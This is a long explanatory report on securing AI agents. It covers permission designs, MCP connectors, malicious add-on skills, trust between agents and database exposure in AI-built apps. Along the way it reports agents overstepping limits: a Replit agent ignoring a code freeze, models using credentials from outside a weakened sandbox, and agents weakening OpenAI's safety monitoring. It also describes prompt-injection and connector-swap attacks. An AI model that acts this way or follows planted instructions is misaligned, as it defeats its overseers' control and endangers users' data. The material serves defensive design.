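Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". Segal adds that an employee who ran a malicious file during a secret job interview has a reason to keep quiet. A company can't revoke credentials it doesn't know are compromised, so Segal advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

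Segal's view fits the findings best, but it leaves open whether the hijacked tool's use of AI mattered. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains what the tool normally did or how it gave the attackers control of other people's computers. If it was an agent that carried out the attackers' requests with its own wider access, it was a confused deputy. If the attackers logged in to a poorly protected internal service, ordinary administration software with the same access would have worked just as well. In either case, the tool could reach machines that the second engineer's account presumably could not, and access controls can limit that reach even if the model is no harder to fool.

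## Who decides whether an action is allowed

A credential's scope limits what an agent can do. Within that scope, people use the word "permission" for three ways of deciding whether each action goes ahead: an instruction to the model, a request for a person's approval, and a rule that software enforces and the model can't change.

### One deletion, three kinds of permission

Suppose the physiotherapy practice's agent is tidying up after finishing the booking page and proposes to delete a table from the live database. The table holds five years of patients' appointments, but the agent has mistaken it for a leftover from testing.

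The owner may have written an instruction such as "never delete anything from the live database". The orchestration layer adds this instruction to the model's input. The model will usually comply, but no software checks a proposed deletion against the instruction. If the model mistakes the live database for a test copy, or follows some later text instead, the deletion goes ahead and the owner loses the data. An agent on the coding platform Replit ignored a code freeze in much the same way.

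The orchestration layer can instead pause and ask the owner to approve the deletion. The owner knows whether the practice still needs those appointments, information the software lacks. But the prompt probably shows a database command that the owner can't read, and the owner may have already answered dozens of other prompts that day.

With an enforced rule, the database checks the agent's token, finds that it doesn't cover deleting tables, and returns an error, whatever the agent's reasons. It would refuse even if the owner wanted the table deleted, and the owner would then have to delete it from another account.

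Products often combine these methods. Claude Code has fixed permission rules, prompts that ask the user for approval, and an automatic mode in which a model assesses proposed actions. A reviewing model is separate from the agent, but text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. The reviewer's verdict can also vary from one run to the next.

### The argument for enforcement outside the model

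*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the case for enforced rules, as do Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers can mislead a model, and a model can make mistakes without any attacker.
2. A written instruction influences a model but doesn't bind it.
3. Software outside the model can check every action before it takes effect.
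4. Therefore, software outside the model should enforce the limits that matter.

Few people dispute that models are fallible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that attackers repeatedly got past model-based defences in image recognition and are now doing the same with language models. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use on people. A filter that looks for crude commands would miss many of these attacks.

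An agent can break its instructions because nothing outside the model enforces them. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw and three similar personal assistants, which keep their instructions in text files. The files guide the model's output, but text the model reads later can override them.

The same researchers tried 16 attacks on the four assistants, all running the same model, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five of the attacks tested the sandbox. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five. Nanobot resisted all five, while IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed one because of a small mistake in their protections. The assistants also differed in their instructions, but most of the gap in results probably came from the software around the model. Two other attacks, reading another user's data and sending messages to outsiders,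 worked on all four assistants, none of which had software to prevent them.

A reference monitor is software that permits or rejects each request. It works only if every request passes through it, the agent can't tamper with it, and its rules are correct. OpenAI's block on internet access failed because the package server provided another route to the internet, and Codex's check failed because it trusted a command based on its name.

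Getting the rules right may be harder than enforcing them. The owner might want nothing sensitive to be shared, but a database receives only requests for rows and tables, so somebody has to translate that wish into terms the database can check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that a perfectly enforced policy may still not match what the user wanted, and treats the translation as an unsolved research problem.

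Even so, one advantage of explicit rules over training is that an engineer can remove a permitted action from a working policy and know that everything the policy blocked before is still blocked. Retraining a model to avoid one mistake does not guarantee that it will still avoid the mistakes it avoided before.

### Three objections to fixed rules

One objection is that fixed rules don't account for what the user asked for. Sending money is legitimate if the user asked the agent to refund a customer, but unauthorized if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or block them in both.

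Actions that are each allowed can cause harm when combined. For example, an agent that is allowed to read patient records and send email could email those records to someone who shouldn't see them. A rule that checks each action separately can't catch this.

Rules tight enough to prevent all this can also keep agents from completing legitimate tasks if the rules stay fixed from one request to the next. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports a test in which agents received two tasks in a row. When the rules written for the first task stayed in force, the agents completed the second in 7 of 60 sessions. With new rules for each request, they completed it in 41 of 60.

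All three objections suggest that the rules should depend on the task and on what the agent has already done. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposed an early version of this, in which a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it. The design has trouble with requests such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", because the model writes the policy before anyone has opened the email.

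### AgentKernel

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe a more ambitious design. AgentKernel is a layer of software between an agent and everything it uses, including the model, the tools and the stored data. It combines three sets of permissions: what the agent's developer allows, what the organisation running the agent allows, and what the current context allows. The agent gets only the actions that appear in all three sets:

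S(effective) = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context)

For the practice's agent, the developer might allow reading, adding, changing and deleting records, and the practice might allow everything except deleting. If the agent has just opened an unfamiliar web page, the rules for that context might allow only reading. The agent can then only read, so it can't change or delete the old appointments. If one of the three sets of permissions is too broad, the other two can still block an action, but all three could be too broad at once.

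AgentKernel checks each action before and after it runs. It first applies fixed rules to the proposed tool call. If the rules can't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal, and it can refer the decision to a person. Before the tool starts, AgentKernel gives the host's kernel a list of the files and network destinations that the tool and any program it launches may use. Afterwards, it compares the record of what happened with what the agent had planned.

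To deal with harmful combinations, AgentKernel tries to work out which sources each item in the agent's memory came from, and labels the item by how trustworthy and how secret those sources are. A session might include the user's preferences, a private email and an extract from a web page. If the whole session took the strictest label, everything in it would count as both untrusted and secret, and the agent could hardly use any of it. With separate labels, AgentKernel could block an email containing patients' details and still let a medical practice's agent send out the opening hours.

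This tracing may not be reliable. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, once a model has mixed text from several sources, the only safe assumption for now is that its output carries all their labels. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between sources and is therefore labeled too leniently.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging each step against everything the agent has done so far, using rules that always give the same answer for the same history. The rules would also use a record shared by all the agents, so that one agent couldn't read patient records and have another send them out.

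In theory, AgentKernel's design answers the objections, but Zou and colleagues have not yet measured its speed or security under realistic conditions. They evaluated it by reasoning about the design and comparing it with six other systems. They took the 15 features they compared from AgentKernel's own architecture and assigned the ratings themselves, using public documents and code. The comparison is therefore not evidence that AgentKernel stops more attacks than the other systems. The claim that its protections let organisations safely give agents more freedom is also untested.

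### A measured version of the same idea

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested task-dependent rules on two collections of tasks. In their system, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy before the agent starts work. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy. A prompt injection on a web page normally can't affect the policy, because the model that writes it never receives the page.

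The policy can depend on earlier steps. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, and can then pay only Acme and only the amount on the invoice. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent fetches the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore decide what the agent may do, but the user accepted that by telling the agent to follow the list.

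To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy would allow any sequence of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. This test is demanding because it doesn't count the model's own resistance to attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of permitted tools.

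The tasks in Toolathlon are longer, and the attacks are designed to misuse tools the task needs. With one model, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for the list. That is a large improvement, but a hijacked agent could still carry out about a third of the attacks.

The rules make the agent only slightly less useful. Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than an unrestricted agent. In 80 runs on a sample of Toolathlon tasks, it succeeded 43 times, compared with 45 for the unrestricted agent. Most of the lost tasks came from wrong guesses about data that the policy's author couldn't see. For example, one policy gave a hotel's name as "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

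When Sapien blocks an action, it tells the agent which condition failed so that it can try again within the rules. This kind of help seems to matter a lot. *APPA* (2026) describes another protective system that guides a blocked agent towards a permitted way to finish. Without that guidance, the agent completed only 35% of one set of tasks.

The objection about usefulness is therefore strong against fixed rules but much weaker against rules written for each task. The objection about intent still partly holds. If the practice's owner asks the agent to "tidy up the database", the policy may well allow it to delete the old appointments, because Sapien doesn't check whether a request is vague or mistaken. The model's interpretation of a request can also vary. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) had a model repeatedly write policies for the same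 tasks, on the setting that should make its output most consistent. The policies had an average similarity of only about 0.76, where 1 means identical.

### Approval fatigue

A person can catch a mistaken request that a rule would let through, so Tiffany and colleagues suggest also having a person confirm high-stakes actions. But people stop reading confirmation prompts when they see too many.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions had gone through on automatic approval, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do (some cases fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it means approving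 whatever the script contains. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how often a prompt prevented harm.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by agents on GitHub. As reviewers gained experience, they approved changes more often and scrutinized them less. Fatigue may explain this, but the agents may also have improved during the roughly seven months of data, or reviewers may have learned which agents they could trust. Reviewing code also differs from answering a permission prompt, although both require the same person to stay alert through a long run of mostly acceptable requests.

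Experienced users may change how they supervise an agent rather than supervise it less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work well for a long coding task, but it wouldn't protect the appointments table, because the deletion would finish before anyone could react.

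*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not because they trust it more. Designers should therefore be careful about inferring preferences from past approvals. A platform that did so could begin to automatically allow actions that its users had approved only for those reasons.

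### Graduated permissions

Most coding agents now try to ask for permission only before riskier actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several designs. Codex allows actions inside its sandbox and asks before any that would reach outside it. Devin asks the user to approve a plan before it starts work, and then the finished change. Cursor lets administrators sort actions into four levels: allow, warn, require an extra check, and deny.

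Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI also let users choose between approving an action once and granting a broader permission for the session or longer. The broader permission avoids many approval prompts, but it still applies if the agent later reads a prompt injection.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that sorts actions by their likely consequences. Agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder or submit a job. For the physiotherapist, a similar scheme might let the agent edit the draft page freely but require approval for any change to the live database.

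There is much less evidence that graduated modes prevent harm than there is of fatigue. Michael and Roesner examined 5 commercial agents and 21 proposed designs, and found that current systems often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated review that they can't inspect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports this result and also describes the AmPermBench test, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Automation reduces the number of prompts, but it can therefore fail where a person's knowledge would help most.

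Better prompts would also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users whether they could undo an action. The physiotherapist can make an informed decision if the prompt says "This permanently deletes 6,000 appointments, and there is no backup", but not if it only shows a line of database code.

### What the model's behaviour contributes

The model's behaviour still matters, because an outside check can only block wrong actions. If the practice's agent wrongly refuses to add a patient's appointment, no rule in the database will add it. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. It gives credit only if the model acts on the first and refuses the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

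The other controls also have less to stop when the model behaves well. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The difference between the two newer models is too small to rank them.

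If the 3.1% rate applied to every task and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one such action would be about 50% after 22 tasks and 96% after 100 (1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰). The real rate may be much lower, because ordinary tasks probably give the model less opportunity for such actions than a test with a weakened sandbox. But an attacker can look for situations where the model behaves worst, and a single stolen credential may be all the attacker needs. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

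Instructions also affect behaviour, sometimes for the worse. When Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on IronClaw with two other models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, the models carried out most of them without objection. The researchers attribute this to the instructions that define the assistant's identity, which encourage a model to be helpful and to assume that its surroundings are safe. Instructions can also make enforcement smoother, as when Sapien shows the agent its policy so that the agent can plan within it. The practice's owner should therefore keep the written instruction not to delete live data, and also deny the agent permission to delete it.

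### Limits that an agent can't edit

An enforced rule can't reliably restrain an agent that can change it, so an agent must not be able to edit its own limits, however it interprets its instructions. These limits include its permission settings, the software that checks its actions, and any account that can change either. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

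Existing products apply this rule unevenly. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, an attacker could change the configuration of OpenClaw and IronClaw through the agent. NemoClaw resisted the same attack because it runs OpenClaw inside a container with a fixed configuration. *PegasusAI Studio* asks for approval before an agent writes to its own configuration, partly because such a change could alter what the agent needs approval for. This is weaker than a ban, since a tired user may approve the change.

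Agents should still be able to write some rules, because they often know project details that a useful rule depends on. *ActPlane* (2026) lets agents write rules for themselves as long as these don't weaken the limits set by a higher authority. Similarly, AgentKernel never gives a new agent more permissions than the agent that started it has. Under these restrictions, the practice's agent could forbid itself or a helper from accessing the appointments table, but only the owner could lift the ban on deleting it.

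## Orchestration layers, connectors and add-ons

The orchestration layer needs wide access because it starts agents, carries out their tool calls, assigns tasks, passes messages between agents, stores what they should remember for later tasks, and can start work on a schedule when nobody is watching. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes a single continuously running program that does most of this and typically accepts network connections. An attacker who takes over that program may gain the credentials and memory of every agent it manages.

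This layer often uses connectors and add-ons made by other people. Connectors link agents to outside services, and add-ons are packages of instructions or code that give an agent new abilities. The physiotherapy practice might use a connector to its calendar service and an add-on that writes appointment reminders.

### A tool call through the Model Context Protocol

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests between agents and outside services that Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard. The protocol's July release notes report nearly half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

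In MCP, the connector is a server that offers tools, and the orchestration layer contains a client that uses them. For example, when a patient asks for an appointment, the practice's agent books it through the calendar connector.

| Step | What happens | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| List | The client asks the server for its tools and receives their names, descriptions and required inputs | Identity: is this the server the practice chose? Content: has a description changed since someone approved it? |
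| Choose | The model reads the descriptions and proposes adding the appointment | Permission: does the task need this tool, and must a person approve its use? |
| Call | The client sends the tool's name and inputs, along with a credential | Identity: whose credential is it, and is it meant for this server? Permission: may this caller change this calendar? Content: are the date and patient number valid? |
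| Act | The server makes the change in the calendar service | Permission: may the server make this change for this customer? |
| Return | The server sends back a result, which the client passes to the model | Content: does the result have the expected form, and does it contain text that the model could mistake for instructions? |

The Model Context Protocol specification *Tools* (2026) requires some of these checks. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call them and sanitize their outputs. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, a malicious connector could label a deletion tool as read-only to avoid an approval prompt. The specification only recommends most other client safeguards, including asking the user before sensitive operations and checking results before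 the model reads them.

The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. A connector can therefore follow the message format and still skip the security checks. In guidance published in May 2026, the NSA points out that even authentication is optional. The current version of the protocol, released two months later, still allows servers that don't authenticate callers.

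The July version removed sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could recognise later requests as part of the same session. Now every request has to include the client's name, its capabilities and any credential the server requires. Any program can supply any name, so the server has to rely on the credential. This fits the principle of complete mediation, because a server can no longer accept a request on the basis of an earlier one in the same session.

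Some tasks still take several calls. A server can give the model a reference number for, say, a half-finished booking, and the model sends the number back with the next call. The specification does not treat the number as proof of permission, and advises servers to check on every call whether the caller may use it. If a server has no authentication, anyone who has the number can use it, so the number should be hard to guess and should expire.

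A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user something. It returns the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to get confirmation before a query deletes data. A confirmation request from the server is useful because it doesn't rely on the client's developers to add one.

### Flaws in the orchestration server

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and their workflows in a visual editor. Its users can publish a workflow for anyone to run, so one address on the server accepts requests without a login. Until version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw, a visitor could also send that address a new workflow containing code, and the server would run it. According to GCVE, a public vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded in March 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw and could automate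 their attacks.

Langflow had needed a similar repair in 2025, when another endpoint let people run code without logging in. According to researchers quoted by Security Affairs, the developers then required a login for this endpoint, but by design every ordinary user could still run code on the server. A single stolen password could therefore give an attacker control of the server, so it is safer to keep it in a sandbox away from unrelated credentials.

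n8n, another open-source tool, connects services into automated workflows, some of which start when someone fills in a web form. NVD's *CVE-2026-21858 Detail* explains that in versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0, some of these workflows let an outsider read files on the server without logging in. Requiring a login isn't always possible, since a booking form has to accept strangers, so the server must safely handle whatever they submit. The project's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling*, gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026) dates the advisory to 7 January. Only servers with a vulnerable workflow were exposed, and upgrading to version 1.121.0 removes the flaw.

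An orchestration layer that strangers cannot reach directly can also be at risk, because they may still influence the model's output. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. In both, the framework trusted text the model produced.

In the Python edition, a search feature inserted a value from the model, such as a city name, into a line of code and ran that line. A prompt injection could get the model to supply code instead of a city name. The developers had anticipated this and added a block list of dangerous terms, but Microsoft's researchers found a way around it. Version 1.39.4 permits only a short list of harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, with a block list as an extra layer.

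The second flaw affected the .NET edition, in which agents could run code in a cloud sandbox. A helper function on the host copied files out of the sandbox. Microsoft's developers had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host each file went. An attacker who misled the model could have used the function to plant a program on the host, even though the sandbox worked correctly. Version 1.71.0 hides the function from the model and provides a check on the destination for developers who call it from their own code.

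Microsoft advises developers to treat any input a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. In a June follow-up, Microsoft (2026) reported that a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a tool for prototyping agents, exposed the agent's host to untrusted web content.

### Connectors that accept too much

On 1 May 2025 the work-management software company Asana launched an MCP server so that customers could use their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users in another. UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack was involved. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and that the data at risk included project details, discussions and uploaded files. The exposure lasted about a month, though TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed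 your data* notes that each user's access scope limited what was exposed.

Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. Lyons, writing for The Register, found no details of the coding error in the company's incident report, so outsiders can't tell which check failed. If a connector uses one powerful account for all customers, only its own code keeps their data separate. On-behalf-of tokens reduce the risk of a leak, because the underlying service can refuse to release another customer's data even if the connector has a bug.

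A connector should also refuse any token that wasn't issued specifically for it, even if the token is otherwise valid. MCP, which Anthropic created, requires this check. Without it, a dishonest connector could take the token that the practice's agent sends it and use that token to get into the practice's other services.

The NSA's guidance includes two more cases. In the first, MCP Inspector, a program for testing connectors during development, accepted messages without verifying them, and an attacker could use it to run code. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. In the second, users gave GitHub's connector blanket permission to act for them in both public and private projects. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private project and publish its contents in a public one. The connector was allowed to do both, so the remedy is a token with a narrower scope.

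### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a public registry, ClawHub, for add-ons called skills. A skill is mostly written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. OpenClaw warns in its security notice that a skill has access to the agent's tools and data, and that a malicious one could steal information or send messages in the user's name.

Malicious skills appeared on the ClawHub registry within weeks of its release. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites a count of 341 by the security company Koi Security and an analysis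 by Bitdefender in which about 17% of the skills were malicious. The studies examined different samples, so none gives a reliable rate for the whole registry.

OpenClaw responded by having the scanning service VirusTotal examine every new skill. The service checks whether it has seen the files before and, if it hasn't, uses a language model to assess what the skill does. The registry automatically approves skills that look harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw says the scan is "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in plain language won't match any known virus signature.

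Unit 42's follow-up supports this warning. Between February and May 2026, its researchers found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two installed software that steals passwords from Macs. Another included a file larger than many scanners will process. A registry could block such files by rejecting any it can't scan in full. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that published them. In June it announced that Nvidia would also help screen skills.

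The two remaining skills made money from the agents that installed them. One got agents to pool cryptocurrency for a coin launch that favoured the operator. The other, a financial adviser, downloaded a list of products from its publisher's server each time it ran and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without altering the skill, so even a daily scan of the package would have missed any change. Unit 42 recommends comparing the addresses a skill contacts with those in its documentation. Limits on outbound access could also block the undocumented addresses.

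Connectors can also change after a user approves them. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp connector and a malicious one. The malicious connector showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with one that misled the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. A client could catch this by storing the approved description and asking for approval again if it changes, but the NSA found that trusted connectors can often change without new approval.

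Installing an add-on gives "complete control over the agent's identity", according to Unit 42. This fairly describes an assistant that runs with all its user's privileges, as OpenClaw's main session did by default. It is less true where a platform gives each tool its own sandbox and credential. The reminder add-on, for example, needs to see tomorrow's appointments and draft messages, but does not need the practice's treatment notes.

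### How trust spreads between agents

An agent receives messages from other agents as text, in the same input as the instructions it is supposed to follow. For example, one of the practice's agents might read a web page about public holidays, wrongly conclude that the practice closes on Fridays, and tell the scheduling agent, which then cancels Friday's appointments. If the first agent also saves the conclusion in shared memory, another agent may turn away Friday bookings a month later, when nobody remembers where the information came from.

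A planted instruction can travel the same way. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 experiment by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. The survey argues that platforms should treat an agent's message as a limited contribution to the work, with no authority to direct other agents. Problems can also spread without an attacker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how small errors can grow into a wrong conclusion shared by a whole group of agents. At OpenAI, agents exchanged information through a package server not intended as a message channel, so a platform's operators may not know which agents influence one another.

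*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent gives up a correct answer because of another agent's message. One agent drafted an answer. A second agent had its own evidence, such as text passages or the structure of a database, which stayed the same whether the draft was shown or hidden. The study used five sets of questions and five models as the second agent.

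The second agent could answer correctly on its own in 2,667 cases, but in 297 of them (11.1%) it gave a wrong answer after seeing the first agent's draft. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. These rates include cases where the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone was presumably higher. The researchers examined 82 of the wrong answers and found that 77 matched the first agent's specific mistake.

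The second agent lost far fewer correct answers when it tried again without the draft. On the database questions, one model lost 17 correct answers with the draft and 2 without it. When the researchers reversed the conclusions of some drafts, the second agent's answers tended to change to match. These results are good evidence that the drafts caused the errors.

A platform can't rely on a warning label to stop one agent's mistake from misleading another. Labelling the first agent's draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the second agent to prioritize its evidence. Having the second agent answer first and then read the draft didn't solve the problem either.

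Removing every message would do more harm than good, because correct drafts often helped. On the database questions, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, while removing a correct one lowered it by about 20.7. If a fraction p of the drafts a filter removes are wrong, the filter breaks even when 10.9p = 20.7(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.66. On another question set, wrong drafts did less damage, and about 94% of the removed drafts would have to be wrong for the filter to break even.

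The main model writing the drafts was GPT-4o mini, which is old and weak by current standards. Drafts from stronger models contained fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still override correct answers. The experiment covered a single handoff between two agents that answered questions or wrote code, so its percentages don't apply to large groups of agents taking actions.

The scheduling agent's permissions can limit the damage when its judgement fails. A message from another agent shouldn't give it new access, and the scheduling agent could be required to check the opening hours in the practice's own settings before cancelling anything. Shared memory should record where each entry came from, so the owner can trace a false entry and remove anything agents later derived from it.

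### Three agents in separate sandboxes

In April 2026, Perot and Chen published a demonstration on the gVisor project's website in which three agents, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, ran on one machine, each in its own gVisor sandbox. The agents used three different models and talked to each other and their user in a private chat room. The chat server and the program that ran the models also had their own sandboxes.

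The OpenClaw agent could use a web browser, the PicoClaw agent could work with GitHub projects, and Hermes Agent could browse, collect web pages and run code. Hermes Agent's browser, its page collector and the Docker service that ran its code were all in sandboxes separate from the agent, so a malicious web page that took over the browser would still have to escape the browser's sandbox to reach the agent's files.

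gVisor supports only part of Linux, but the demonstration shows that it can run all this software. Perot and Chen report no attempt to break the separation, so the demonstration doesn't show how well it would withstand an attack. All the sandboxes also depended on the same host and on gVisor, so one serious flaw in gVisor could affect every agent. Perot and Chen call the set-up "contrived". To keep it simple, they switched off authentication in OpenClaw's web interface and let agents join any chat room that invited them, and they warn readers not to copy these settings. They also didn't give each of Hermes Agent's tool calls its own gVisor sandbox, partly because gVisor is hard to build into existing applications.

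The sandboxes did not stop OpenClaw from uploading a picture to an outside image-hosting service. It had taken a screenshot of a website but could not display it in its own interface, so it uploaded the image and replied with a link. The picture showed gVisor's public home page, so no harm was done. If the practice's agent did the same with a patient's record, it would leak the record without breaking out of its sandbox.

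For practical use, Perot and Chen suggest putting the agent's main program in a sandbox where it can repair and change itself, and keeping its credentials and the software that decides its permissions outside. The agent then can't rewrite its own limits, and an operator can undo a destructive change. The demonstration didn't fully follow this advice, because PicoClaw's GitHub token was in a settings file inside its sandbox. IronClaw, another assistant, keeps credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing requests.

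Perot and Chen describe gVisor as "necessary, but not sufficient" for securing agents. It is not strictly necessary, since a microVM could provide the separation instead. They are right that it is not sufficient, because neither gVisor nor a microVM would check the messages in the chat room, where all three agents could still read and repeat one another's mistakes.

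## Hosting for AI-built applications: default settings and separation of customers

Once the physiotherapy practice publishes its booking page, strangers can reach it, and the agent that wrote it is done. The safety of the patients' data then depends on the application's access rules and the hosting service's settings. An owner who can't read code will probably leave both as they are, so the platform's defaults matter a great deal.

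### A browser that talks directly to the database

In an older style of web application, the browser reaches the database only through a server. When the browser requests a patient's appointments, for example, the server checks who is logged in before querying the database with a password that stays on the server.

Many AI-built applications have no such server. Supabase and similar companies host databases that accept requests directly from a visitor's browser. The browser sends a public key, included in the page, that identifies the project's database. After a patient logs in, it also sends a token that identifies the patient. This design saves the AI builder from writing a server program and the owner from running one.

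Supabase's *Aikido*, which describes a scanning tool, explains that browsers are expected to have the public key and that the design is only as safe as its row-level security, the database's rules about who may read or change each row. The page's own code can't replace those rules because it runs on the visitor's computer. Even if the page shows patients only their own bookings, a visitor can send the database a different request.

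### Three bookings, two patients and a visitor

Suppose the practice's bookings table has three rows.

| Booking | Patient | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Monday 9:00 | Knee pain |
| 2 | Ben | Monday 10:00 | Back injury |
| 3 | Ana | Thursday 9:00 | Knee pain |

Ana and Ben have accounts. A visitor has no account but has the public key, like everyone who opens the page. If each of them requests the whole table from the database, the result depends on the rules.

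| Row-level security | Ana sees | Ben sees | The visitor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| On, with no rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| On, with a rule that checks only for a login | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Nothing |
| On, with a rule that checks ownership | 1, 3 | 2 | Nothing |

A table with no rules is open to everyone if row-level security is off, but closed if it is on, because the fail-safe default then applies.

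The login rule looks safe to an owner who tests the page without logging in, but it lets Ben read about Ana's knee. If anyone can create an account, the visitor can sign up and read everything too.

Under the ownership rule, the database takes the patient's identity from the login token and returns only the rows that name that patient. Adding, changing and deleting bookings need their own rules, or Ben could make a booking in Ana's name. The receptionist owns no bookings but has to see them all, which requires another rule.

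Row-level security also applies to whole rows, so a rule that let visitors see which times are taken would show them the reason for each appointment. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) recommends keeping sensitive and harmless data in separate tables. The practice could have one table of taken times that anyone may read and another with the patients' details.

In 2025, according to Palmer, Supabase turned on row-level security by default for tables created in its visual table editor, but not for tables created with database code. AI builders normally use code, so this default probably did little for their users, who needed it most.

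### CVE-2025-48757

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that anyone could read the user table of Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Linkable was built with Lovable, a Swedish service that makes applications from written requests. Palmer worked for Replit, one of Lovable's competitors.

To see whether the problem was common, Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wrote a script that visited the sites in Lovable's public showcase. It recorded the database requests that each home page made, then tested whether the database would return more data than the page had requested. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports 303 open database addresses on 170 of the 1,645 sites, or about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services. The script checked only home pages, so it may have missed other open tables.

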